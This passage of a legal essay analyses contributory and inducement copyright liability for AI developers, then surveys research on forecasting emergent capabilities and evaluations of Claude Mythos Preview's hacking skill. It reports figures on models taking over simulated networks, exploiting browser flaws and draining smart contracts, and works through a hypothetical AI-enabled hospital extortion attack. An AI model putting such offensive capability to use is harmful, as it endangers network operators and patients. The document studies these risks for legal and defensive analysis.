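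Judge Jon Tigar refused to dismiss the contributory claim on 5 May 2026, considering only the scripts and not the rest of the toolkit. TorrentFreak's *NVIDIA's Shadow Library Scripts 'Have No Other Purpose' Than Infringement, Judge Rules* (2026) quotes him as writing that the plaintiffs alleged the scripts had "no other purpose than to speed up the process of infringement". This alleged purpose distinguished them from Sony's recorders and Cox's internet service. He also let the inducement theory proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation*, he dismissed the vicarious claim, with permission to try again, because the plaintiffs had shown only that NVIDIA controlled its own tools, not that it could stop customers from obtaining or using the books.

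Frankfurt Kurnit stresses that the judge had to take the authors' allegations as true at this stage, and that the evidence may not support the claim. The Pile combines many collections, including Wikipedia articles and books whose copyright has expired. NVIDIA argued that it had trained one of its models on parts of The Pile that did not include the disputed books. If a customer could do the same, even the scripts would have a lawful use.

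Still, the judge's choice of what to examine is well supported in patent law, where the test began. In *Ricoh v. Quanta* (2008), the federal appeals court that hears patent cases held that a seller of disc drives could not escape liability merely by putting a component with no lawful use inside a larger product that had many. A year later, in *Lucent v. Gateway*, the same court judged the date-picking tool in Microsoft Outlook's calendar by itself, although people mostly use Outlook for other things. On this reasoning, the company in the last row of the table could not escape liability for its hacking tool by building it into the model.

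A court could take this approach too far. If it treated a photocopier's ability to copy novels without permission as a separate thing, every photocopier would fail the test, because that ability has no lawful use by definition. The scripts and the date-picker were different because programmers wrote each as a distinct piece of software, and the companies could have left them out and sold everything else.

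### What is the product when the product is a model?

A court that wanted to examine only part of a general-purpose model could choose among several parts, some of which resemble NVIDIA's scripts much more than others do.

Published model weights have the broadest range of uses, which makes them easy to compare to a video recorder. But Lee and colleagues point out that a video recorder doesn't come with a library of copyrighted works inside it. If a model produces something close to a protected work, most of the information came from the model, not the user's prompt. A court might therefore decide that the weights are themselves an infringing copy, in which case the developer would be directly liable and the Betamax rule would not apply.

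Justice Stevens had drawn a similar line in 1984, when he distinguished Kalem, the company that filmed *Ben-Hur*, from Sony because Kalem had supplied the work itself, while Sony supplied only equipment. Similarly, the stranger who attacks the hospital may contribute little more than a target and an instruction, leaving the model to work out how to get in. This is a good reason to distrust the comparison with a video recorder, but it does not make the weights fail the test, because they still have all their lawful uses.

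A hosted service is a slightly different product because the developer stays involved. Writing before *Cox*, Lee and colleagues expected a hosted service to lose the protection of the Betamax rule once a copyright owner told the developer about a specific infringing output, as Napster had. On that view, a developer was safer publishing its weights and giving up control than hosting the model and watching for misuse, which is a poor incentive. *Cox* largely removed that incentive from contributory liability, but the incentive persists in vicarious liability, where a developer that can still stop its users is easier to sue than one that has given up that power.

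How a seller sets up a general article can also change what it is good for. Lee and colleagues mention a 1996 case about a distributor who sold high-speed duplicating machines together with blank cassettes cut to the exact length of Michael Jackson's cassettes. Blank tape has many lawful uses, but few customers need it in that exact length.

AI developers can offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 described them as the same underlying model, like Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before them. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. A court would see one product if it judged the weights and two if it judged what customers receive. The second view is more sensible, because someone who wants to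 attack a hospital is in a very different position with Mythos than with Fable.

But neither configuration would fail if the two were judged separately. Fable refuses more of the dangerous requests, and its users make an enormous number of harmless ones. Mythos can do more damage if misused, but Anthropic chooses who can use it, and a security firm testing a client's network is using it lawfully. The share of lawful use might even be higher for Mythos. A configuration would be in real danger of failing only if it combined loose safeguards with customers who mostly wanted to break the law, and it would then fail mostly because of the seller's choice of customers.

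Of the candidates, a single feature is most like NVIDIA's scripts. Suppose the company in the hospital case had shipped its model with a program that searched for vulnerable networks, broke into them and locked their files until the owners paid. A court could judge that program alone, and it would fail the test. A program that only searched for flaws and checked whether an attacker could exploit them would pass, because network owners pay for that service.

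A fine-tuned version could also fail the test by itself. Someone might download a model's weights, train them further on examples of extortion software and sell the result to criminals. In discussing fair use, Lee and colleagues consider a fine-tuned model that is used mostly for infringement. The new training data might have created the infringing uses or drawn out uses that were latent in the original model. They ask whether, in the second case, those uses should also count against the original, and they leave the question open. Under the Betamax rule, the answer would rarely change the result for the original model, because even if every extortion program written with the fine-tuned version counted against it, those programs would be added to the same billion uses as before.

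### An ability nobody wrote separately

The hospital's real complaint is about the model's ability to break into networks. The company did not ship an extortion program, and nobody fine-tuned the model for crime. The ability came with the model's general skill at programming, and no engineer wrote it as a separate file that the company could have left out.

Developers can try to remove an ability after training, but this tends to remove other abilities too. Lee and colleagues give the example of an image model that draws Elsa, the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. To stop it from drawing her, a developer might have to steer it away from all cartoon characters with blond hair and blue dresses, which would also stop it from drawing Alice in Wonderland or Cinderella at the ball. Lawful and unlawful uses probably overlap even more in network intrusion. A programmer repairing a security flaw has to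 understand how an attacker would use it, and a model that could not recognise such flaws would be worse at repairing them.

A court might still judge the ability to find and exploit security flaws in isolation, as though it were a standalone script. The hospital would probably lose even then, because security consultants use that ability lawfully in their work. Its lawyers could narrow the description to breaking into networks without permission, but by the same reasoning every photocopier would fail the test if its use were described as unlawful copying.

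They would do better to point to the safeguards, which the company did choose one by one. Perhaps it could have added a filter that caught the stranger's requests, much as Justice Blackmun thought Sony might have added a jamming circuit. Judge Posner would have wanted to know how much the filter would have cost and how many attacks it would have stopped. Under the *Cox* majority's version of the test, neither figure matters, because a model without the filter has all the lawful uses of a model with it.

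## Can a developer induce a use it never had in mind?

A developer cannot induce a use it never had in mind, because inducement requires intending that use. But the intention can form after training. A company that discovers an unplanned ability in its model and then promotes it for unlawful uses can be as liable as one that built the ability on purpose. If it releases the model without mentioning the ability, it probably isn't liable for inducement.

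A product's lawful uses are no defence to an inducement claim, because a plaintiff who has other evidence of intent doesn't need a court to infer it from the product. Plaintiffs suing the developer of a general-purpose model therefore have a better chance with inducement than with the other basis for liability that *Cox* left open.

### Napster's former users

Grokster and StreamCast, the defendants in the 2005 *Grokster* case, gave away file-sharing software. Unlike Napster, they ran no central index. A search went from one user's computer to others, so neither company could see which files people copied. People downloaded well over 100 million copies of the software and, as both companies knew, used it mostly to copy music and films without permission. The lower courts still ruled for the companies because the software had lawful uses and nobody had shown that the companies knew of specific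 infringements while contributing to them.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Souter held that a company is liable for its users' infringement if it distributes a product with the object of promoting that infringement, as shown by "clear expression or other affirmative steps." His opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, draws on three kinds of evidence.

The main evidence was that both companies had courted people who wanted to infringe. StreamCast's executives planned to capture Napster's users once a court shut Napster down, and they showed banner advertisements to people using Napster-compatible programs. One proposed advertisement included a warning that Napster would soon start charging, if the courts didn't close it first, and the question "What will you do to get around it?" StreamCast's chief technology officer wrote, "The goal is to get in trouble with the law and get sued",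 because that was the best way to get into the news. There was less evidence against Grokster, but it had set up its website so that people searching for "Napster" would find it, and it promoted access to popular copyrighted songs in its newsletter. Both companies also helped users who emailed them questions about playing copyrighted films.

Neither company had tried to filter out copyrighted files. StreamCast had turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network.

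Finally, the companies gave the software away and earned their revenue by showing advertisements to people while they used it. More use meant more revenue, and most of the use was infringing. Justice Souter wrote that people looking for the latest release by the band Modest Mouse were certain to outnumber those looking for a free copy of the *Decameron*.

He did not give the three kinds of evidence equal weight. The revenue alone would not have justified inferring unlawful intent. The missing filters counted only because other evidence already pointed to the companies' purpose. In footnote 12, he wrote that a court could not hold a company liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product had substantial lawful uses, because that would come too close to undoing the Betamax rule.

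Two other footnotes help plaintiffs. The evidence did not establish whether StreamCast had ever published its most damaging advertisements, but Justice Souter relied on them because they showed what the company was trying to do. He also wrote that the wrongful act includes both encouraging people to misuse the tool and distributing it. If a court applied this reasoning to the hospital's claim, the hospital would have to prove that the developer intended and encouraged attacks like the one on its network and that somebody carried one out, but not that the attacker had seen an advertisement.

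### A drug with two uses

The Supreme Court made inducement harder to plead on 4 June 2026, in the patent case *Hikma v. Amarin*. Amarin sells Vascepa, a drug that U.S. regulators approved in 2012 for people with very high levels of certain blood fats, and in 2019 for reducing heart risk in a different group of patients. Hikma had invalidated Amarin's patents on the first use, but the second was still patented. U.S. law lets a generic manufacturer in this position sell the drug with a "skinny label", which leaves out the patented use.

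A skinny label doesn't stop a doctor from prescribing the cheaper drug for both uses. Amarin alleged that pharmacists routinely dispensed Hikma's drug for the patented use, and that Hikma had encouraged this. It cited a patient leaflet that warned of side effects in people with heart disease, and press releases that called the product "generic Vascepa" and quoted Vascepa's total sales. The patent appeals court let the case go ahead because a doctor could read these materials as encouragement to prescribe the drug for any approved use.

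Justice Jackson, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected that approach. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Patent Infringement Liability for "Skinny Label" Generic Drugs* (2026), a plaintiff must point to affirmative acts or statements that the defendant designed to encourage infringement, and statements that merely "could stimulate" it are not enough.

The law firm Cooley sorts the Court's reasons into three groups. Some of Hikma's statements had an obvious innocent explanation. A statute required its label to match Amarin's apart from the patented use, and generic manufacturers normally compare their products to the brand. Other allegations concerned things Hikma had failed to say, and omissions are not affirmative steps. The rest were too vague, such as a warning about heart patients, which would be an "implausibly roundabout" way to get doctors to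 prescribe the drug to them. But the justices rejected Hikma's argument that inducement must be express. A hint can be enough if it is affirmative and its meaning is clear to its intended audience.

*Hikma* is a patent case, but the Court relied heavily on *Grokster*. Steptoe's *Supreme Court Reinforces Inducement Pleading Standard* treats "active steps" as a requirement of both patent and copyright law. The Congressional Research Service also expects the decision to matter beyond drugs, and groups it with *Cox* among recent rulings against secondary liability.

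The two inducement decisions are somewhat hard to reconcile. Suppose a developer's executives write privately that they hope criminals will buy their model, and release it with a bland announcement. The plaintiff could rely on *Grokster*, where Justice Souter used unpublished material as evidence of purpose and treated distribution as part of the wrong. The developer could respond that, under *Hikma*, "ordinary acts incident to product distribution" are not active steps. The better reading is probably that a private document can prove why a company acted but cannot replace an outward act of encouragement. The developer would then escape liability, which is uncomfortable given what its executives wanted.

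### What a developer says and shows

An advertisement is the easiest evidence to use. If the company in the hospital case had promoted its model on a forum for extortionists, its purpose would be as clear as StreamCast's. A closer parallel to StreamCast would be a company that waited for a rival chatbot to add safeguards and then advertised to users whose requests the rival had begun to refuse. The inference about its purpose would depend largely on who those users were, since novelists and security researchers complain about refusals too. A slogan like "no limits" might therefore be too vague after *Hikma*, but a promise to write the extortion letters that the rival refuses to write would clearly promote extortion.

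Demonstrations can also prove inducement. Justice Souter cited patent cases in which sales staff showed customers an infringing use, or a promotional film depicted one. But a film of a model breaking into a practice network shows a lawful use. Anthropic's April 2026 paper on Claude Mythos Preview described in detail what that model could do to operating systems and browsers. A criminal could read it as a recommendation, but an obvious alternative explanation for publishing it is that the people who defend those systems needed to know.

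Sample prompts are closer to instructions, and Justice Souter listed instructing customers in an infringing use as evidence of intent. A developer that publishes the words "Spider-Man fighting in the rain" next to the resulting picture shows its customers how to make such a picture. A list of names to use in prompts is more ambiguous. In one lawsuit, a group of artists allege that the chief executive of the image-generation company Midjourney posted the names of about 4,700 artists on Discord, where people used its product, and promoted the list as a description of the styles Midjourney could produce. The artists used the list to support a trademark claim for false endorsement. It would be weaker evidence of inducing copyright infringement, because copyright does not protect a style.

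Evidence from customer support is harder to apply to AI. Grokster and StreamCast sent a clear message when they answered users' questions about pirated films, even though Grokster's founder said he often had not read the emails fully. A hosted model answers a huge number of questions that nobody at the company reads. A court should not treat every answer as the developer's own statement, because a model that explained how to enter a hospital's network would then make its developer an inducer, and the test would depend on what the model could do rather than what the company wanted. A court could reasonably take a different view of a developer that had written standing instructions telling the model to help with such requests, because the developer chose those words.

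Choosing training data is part of designing a product, and under the Betamax rule a court may not infer unlawful intent from design alone, though it may consider evidence of why the company chose the data. A company might train a video model on superhero films because they contain good examples of movement and lighting, or because its staff expect customers to want the superheroes. A message in which an employee gave the second reason would help a film studio prove intent. In the first version of the hospital case, the training proves that the company wanted the ability, but not that it wanted anyone to attack a hospital.

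### Missing filters and metered use

Most large developers have some safeguards, so a plaintiff will usually complain about a gap in them. A gap is weak evidence of purpose, because the developer may not have noticed it or may have decided that a filter would block too many lawful requests. In *Grokster*, the film companies and several sellers of filtering software said that filtering would be easy, but Grokster and some apparently disinterested computer scientists disagreed. Justice Breyer, in a separate opinion, saw this disagreement as a good reason to keep judges out of such questions.

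Some conduct around safeguards is much stronger evidence of inducement. A developer might remove a working filter because the people it stopped were cancelling their subscriptions, or close the accounts of outside researchers who were documenting misuse, much as StreamCast blocked the organisations that were monitoring its network. Because these are actions rather than omissions, a court could more easily treat them as affirmative steps.

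Usage-based pricing is very weak evidence of what the developer of a general-purpose model intended. Developers commonly charge by the amount of text a model processes, so they earn more when people use it more, as Grokster did. But Justice Souter's inference also depended on the fact that most of the use was infringing, so Grokster would have lost most of its business without the infringers. If only 0.009% of a model's uses are harmful, as in the earlier hypothetical of a billion uses a year, losing all of them would barely affect the developer's revenue. The inference is much stronger against someone who fine-tunes a model on extortion software and charges criminals by the message. An image generator could fall anywhere in between, depending on how many subscribers pay mainly to make pictures of characters someone else owns.

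### Infringement by design

The first notable ruling on inducement by an AI developer came in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists' lawsuit mentioned above. Stability AI had released versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as free public downloads. The artists claimed that by doing so, the company induced people who downloaded the program to infringe. Stability answered that it had never promoted the program for infringement.

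Judge Orrick refused to dismiss the claim in August 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) relied partly on a boast by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. Stability called this an isolated remark.

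The judge's broader reason concerned how the program works. The artists alleged that Stable Diffusion was built largely on copyrighted images and necessarily uses copies or protected elements of them whenever somebody runs it. They also cited academic papers showing that training images sometimes reappear in the output. Judge Orrick thought it plausible, at that stage, that Stability had created the program "to facilitate that infringement by design". Stability argued that any such copies were a glitch, and he left that question to be decided on the evidence.

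He also allowed an inducement claim against Runway, which allegedly helped train one version of the program. The artists had no comparable statement from anyone at Runway, but he found it enough that Runway must have known how the program used its training images, had distributed the program through popular coding websites, and had sold products that contained it.

The case was still before Judge Orrick in late August 2026, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), and no known ruling addresses how *Cox* affects the inducement claims. The claim against Runway now looks very weak because it amounts to knowledge plus ordinary distribution, and the Supreme Court has since held that neither knowledge (*Cox*) nor ordinary distribution (*Hikma*) is enough.

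The claim against Stability is somewhat stronger because the chief executive made a remark that a listener could take as an invitation to copy the images, though he may simply have been impressed by how small the file was. The theory of infringement by design depends on how often Stable Diffusion reproduces protected work. If it does so every time it runs, then promoting any use of it promotes infringement, and it might also count as tailored to infringement. If it does so only occasionally, Stability is in much the same position as the maker of a video recorder. Stability pointed out that the artists did not dispute that the program could make pictures with no substantial similarity to their own.

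### Spider-Man in the advertisements

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. had much better evidence against MiniMax, the name two companies in Shanghai and Singapore use, which offer the video generator Hailuo AI. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, MiniMax marketed the product as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". It advertised on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with AI-generated images and videos of the studios' superheroes, and it paid Instagram users to promote the product with more of them. It kept offering the service after the studios complained in writing.

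In 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the case. It held that this targeted advertising was an affirmative step to induce infringement, which was enough to plead contributory liability. Hailuo AI can presumably make many lawful videos, but the court did not have to consider them to reach this result. The ruling should remain sound under *Cox* and *Hikma* because it rests on what MiniMax showed to customers. The studios still have to prove their allegations, and a court could find that the advertisements were less central than they appear in the complaint.

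The same studios are having more difficulty with Midjourney, which Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. sued in 2025. A court in Los Angeles combined their cases, and in July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to reject the contributory claim on the written allegations alone. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) summarises Midjourney's argument that a provider is not liable merely because some users exploit its service to infringe, and that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement. Midjourney also denied displaying copyrighted material or encouraging users to produce it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

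The studios responded that Midjourney was misreading *Cox*, which still allows claims that a company intentionally promoted infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* describes their filing). They are plainly right about the law, but the parties dispute whether the studios have alleged any promotion. In its August reply, Midjourney argued that the studios rely on unreasonable inferences and other people's conduct, none of it "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (covered in MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). The Supreme Court used both adjectives in *Hikma*, citing *Grokster*, so the standard comes from copyright law as well as patent law.

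Judge Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), and no later ruling is known. The studios have a reasonable chance if he treats pictures in a company's gallery as the company's statements even when users made them. Otherwise, the studios will need something that Midjourney's staff wrote or published.

In September, a magistrate judge approved an agreement requiring Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a copy of all the images and videos, with their captions, that it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. The captions may show how far Midjourney taught its models to connect characters' names with their appearance, which could help the studios argue that Midjourney itself infringed. But this evidence cannot save a contributory claim that fails on the written allegations, and teaching a model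 what a character looks like is not the same as urging customers to generate images of it.

### Abilities that nobody planned

AI claims have the best chance under the new decisions when the developer published or supplied something for the unlawful use. In MiniMax's case, this was its advertisements. NVIDIA, which also failed to get a contributory claim dismissed, allegedly supplied scripts for downloading The Pile, a broad text dataset that contained the plaintiffs' books. The New York Times, which relied mainly on examples of ChatGPT's output, dropped its claim after *Cox*.

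This matters for emergent capabilities, which are abilities that smaller or earlier models lack and that appear in larger or later ones without anyone building them separately. Nobody designed an emergent capability for a purpose that a court could examine, but inducement doesn't require such a purpose. Suppose MiniMax's engineers had never thought about superheroes and were surprised that their model could draw them. Once the marketing department put the superheroes in an advertisement, the company would have adopted that use and could not rely on the engineers' surprise as a defence.

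In the third version of the hospital case, testers discover shortly before launch that the model can break into networks. The company could advertise the model to people who want to break into others' systems, or it could publish a launch page that mentions only programming. The model and the damage to the hospital would be the same either way, but the company would have induced something only in the first case. If it kept quiet at launch and began advertising to criminals three months later, the advertisements would be little evidence that it had intended the attacks that had already happened, unless older documents showed that it had wanted them all along.

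Outside copyright, even open marketing may not be enough to show inducement. MiniMax's advertisements showed pictures of Spider-Man, which the studios say customers have no right to make. But an advertisement that says a model can find a way into almost any network describes a service that the hospital itself might want to buy. To induce a crime, the advertiser would have to point customers towards breaking in without permission, which a company with competent lawyers is unlikely to do.

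### Does this reward careful wording?

An obvious objection to inducement liability is that it punishes indiscretion. StreamCast lost largely because its executives wrote down what they wanted. A company that left no such record could have given away the same software to the same people and earned the same advertising revenue, and under footnote 12 its failure to add filters would not have been enough by itself to make it liable. *Hikma* makes careful drafting even more valuable. Hikma's website stated that its drug was approved for fewer uses than Vascepa, and the justices counted that in the company's favour. A developer can expect similar credit for terms of use that forbid hacking, whether or not its customers read them.

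Avoiding explicit encouragement does not always protect a company, since implicit encouragement counts if its audience clearly understands it. Lawyers can also obtain internal messages, as they did from StreamCast, although a company can train its staff to write less. Staying silent also used to make it harder to attract users. A file-sharing network is of little use until many people are sharing files on it, so StreamCast had to find Napster's users and tell them that it had what they wanted. The legal risk of encouraging users therefore made that kind of business harder to start.

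The last answer is much less convincing for a general-purpose model. Its developer attracts millions of people by advertising help with essays and spreadsheets, and some of them will want to misuse the model. They don't need an advertisement to learn whether it can break into a network, because they can try it. The developer loses almost no revenue by never mentioning that ability, so the threat of liability for encouragement does little to change how it builds or releases the model.

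Liability for statements could also discourage developers from publicly describing their models' dangerous abilities, since plaintiffs could quote a frank account. *Hikma* largely removes this danger because a truthful account written to warn defenders, in the form other developers use, has an obvious explanation other than encouraging crime. But a developer that publishes nothing is just as safe from an inducement claim, and hospital network operators then learn less about what might be used against them.

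## Are the harmful capabilities of general-purpose models really unintended?

Many harmful capabilities of general-purpose models are unintended in that the developer did not aim for them, but very few are of a kind that nobody could have foreseen. Although developers have trouble predicting when a model will acquire an ability and how strong that ability will be, they and outside researchers had named the most worrying kinds, including hacking, well before any model was good at them.

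In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." This helps the company in the hospital case, which would tell a court that nobody designed its model to break into networks. But a developer can expect a capability it didn't design, just as someone who leaves milk out in July knows it will go sour without choosing which bacteria will grow in it.

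The word "emergent" adds to the confusion, because people use it both for abilities that appear suddenly and for abilities that nobody wanted. A developer may build a larger model because it hopes that new abilities will appear. An ability that nobody wanted may also improve slowly and visibly for years.

### Sudden jumps

The idea that abilities appear without warning owes much to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than guessing and large ones did much better. One test covered adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, in a model with 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA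 models made the same jump at about 10²³ operations, so a researcher who expected them to match GPT-3's threshold would have been wrong by a factor of five.

Experts have also misjudged why models failed to improve at a task as they grew. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that its basic design was the cause and suggested trying another. Google's later PaLM model, with 540 billion weights, beat chance without the major design changes they had suggested.

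Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many such jumps come from how researchers score the models. If a task has *L* independent steps and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the whole task with probability *p*ᴸ. For a task with ten steps, the results are as follows.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
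|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Between the first row and the last, the model's accuracy on single steps rises by less than a quarter, while its success on the whole task rises about eightfold. A researcher who credits only perfect answers will therefore see an ability appear where marking each step would show steady improvement.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many characters of an answer were wrong, instead of whether the whole answer was right, the jump disappeared. They also added more test questions and found that the smaller models got some answers right, but too few for a short test to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced artificial emergence in image models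 by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

This criticism does not apply to every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports scores on two sets of exam questions, based on the probability that the model gave to the right answer. That probability can rise gradually, but the scores began to rise only after the model had become good enough at predicting text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes several continuous measures that changed abruptly at the same point in a small model's training.

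*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of this dispute, asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden on one measure and gradual on another. A court would not need to settle this, because it would use the two measures for different purposes. The all-or-nothing score is the better guide to the danger, since only a completed cyberattack would shut down a hospital. The gradual score better shows what the developer could have foreseen, and a developer that recorded only completed attacks would have made its own surprise more likely.

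### Forecasting an ability

Developers can predict a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, very accurately from the amount of computation they plan to use. They have much more trouble predicting what the model will be able to do, especially on tasks that every existing model fails, because earlier models' scores on those tasks show no upward trend to extrapolate.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) estimated how capable a model must be before it can do a task from only the few examples in its prompt. They fine-tuned weak models on examples of the task, and the ability appeared in less capable models than it otherwise would have. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models. They measured this effect for different amounts of data, then extrapolated back to models that had not been fine-tuned.

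They based their forecasts on saved copies of an open model with 3 billion weights and checked them against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four standard tests they tried, the forecast fell within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true point. They could forecast successfully from models trained with about a quarter of the necessary computation for two of the tests and about half for the other two.

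That is not much warning. OpenAI had forecast performance across a thousandfold difference in computation, but only on tasks that its models could already partly do. Snell and colleagues also tried a difficult programming test on which Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights, and probably between 250 and 500 billion, but had no model of that size to check this against. Breaking into a network requires a combination of many skills, and they warned that fine-tuning might work less well for agents, which have to combine skills in this way.

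In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran expert-written solutions through a model and recorded how well it predicted each next piece of text. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step. The researchers used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, to forecast its scores at step 1.4 million. Their average error on ten tests was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation.

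Those figures come from a single training run and fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and Patel and colleagues did not try the method on agents. The method also works only once training has started, which is too late for deciding whether to train the model but early enough for deciding whether to stop.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) would be more useful to a developer planning a new model. The researchers gathered scores for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each of six tests, they estimated a ceiling, the score that 98% of models with the same pretraining computation do not exceed. On four of the tests, the ceiling from one period fitted the next period's models to within two percentage points, but the ceiling on difficult mathematics kept rising.

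Zhang and colleagues also found that models fresh from pretraining were already close to the ceiling on a test of broad knowledge but well below it in mathematics. Much of the attainable mathematical skill therefore depended on further training, the stage at which developers choose functions most deliberately. This weakens the claim that abilities simply emerge as models get larger. Hacking also requires long chains of reasoning, so it may resemble mathematics more than general knowledge in this respect, but they did not test it.

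The most exact forecasts are of when an ability will appear during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained tiny two-layer models on an artificial language and watched for induction, the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "seven" followed "blue" earlier, the model predicts "seven" when "blue" appears again. A simpler mechanism, which looks back at the preceding word, always formed before induction, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the run.

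Howe used 15 runs to set a forecast window 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared inside the window in all 15 remaining runs. With the rule fixed in advance, the forecast worked in 10 out of 10 runs of a slightly different model and 9 out of 10 in a new language. But in a language Howe designed to fool the forecast, the early sign appeared in all ten models that could never acquire the ability, and Howe had to add a second signal to prevent false alarms.

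Howe says that this does not establish anything about frontier models. Researchers know what comes before induction, but not what comes before most of the abilities that worry them. Howe could also train dozens of models on a single consumer graphics card, while a company trains its largest model once and so has no set of earlier runs from which to calculate a window.

In 2025, a company could not have used any of these methods to predict how good its next model would be at attacking an operating system. But to decide whether to prepare for hacking, a company only needs to know that its models are likely to get better at it, not when or by how much, and it can judge that from its previous models. By early 2026 those models could partly do the task, and forecasting works best when models already have partial success.

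### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill is probably the best-known claim that a dangerous ability was unintended. Claw Times quotes the original sentence: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, makes the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. The original wording is narrower because it does not rule out ordinary programming exercises in which the model had to find or repair a security flaw, so a plaintiff would want to see the training records.

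The best independent measurements are in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The institute's staff gave the model expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded 73% of the time, and no model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. They also built a simulated company network and estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps required to take it over. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had done so.

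These tests were easier than real attacks in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. The institute could not say in April whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. The model also failed to finish a second simulation involving industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary computers in that network, so the result says little about its skill with the equipment.

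The 32-step network illustrates Schaeffer and colleagues' point about scoring. Counting only complete attacks shows a jump from none in ten for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, to three in ten for Mythos Preview. But the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22. If the steps were independent and equally hard, which they surely aren't, a model that got each step right about 96% of the time would finish three times in ten, while one that did so 90% of the time would finish about three times in a hundred.

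Other evidence suggests that Anthropic could see this kind of ability coming. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, models already had sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025, and Opus 4.6 brought a notable jump in February 2026. In 2025 Anthropic also helped build a test of one such skill, in which models try to steal money from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues recount that the simulated takings had been doubling every 1.1 months for models before Opus 4.5. Anthropic expected the growth to level off eventually, but in May 2026 it found that the takings of its newer models were doubling every 0.7 months.

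The size of the improvement was harder to anticipate. Cheng and colleagues describe a test built on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Mythos Preview was able to run arbitrary code in 21 cases. No other model did this under the same conditions, and the only other successful entry on the public scoreboard did it in two cases, using proprietary software. On a broader set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview produced 157 working attacks through the intended flaw, while Opus 4.6 produced 15.

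According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, early signs during training suggested that the model would have very strong general capabilities. This worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. Anthropic made that version available internally on 24 February, and it reports that it found the leap in hacking ability during testing. Anthropic (2026) likewise described its programme for sharing the model with defenders as a response to capabilities it had "observed". On this evidence, Anthropic foresaw that the model would have this kind of ability but learned how strong it was through testing.

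Anthropic attributes the hacking skill to better coding, reasoning and autonomy, so any company trying to improve those three things should expect hacking skill too. Cheng and colleagues predicted in May that models of this strength would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. A competitor that read either statement could still say it never aimed at hacking, but it would have trouble saying the result surprised it.

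### Developers that aim and developers that watch

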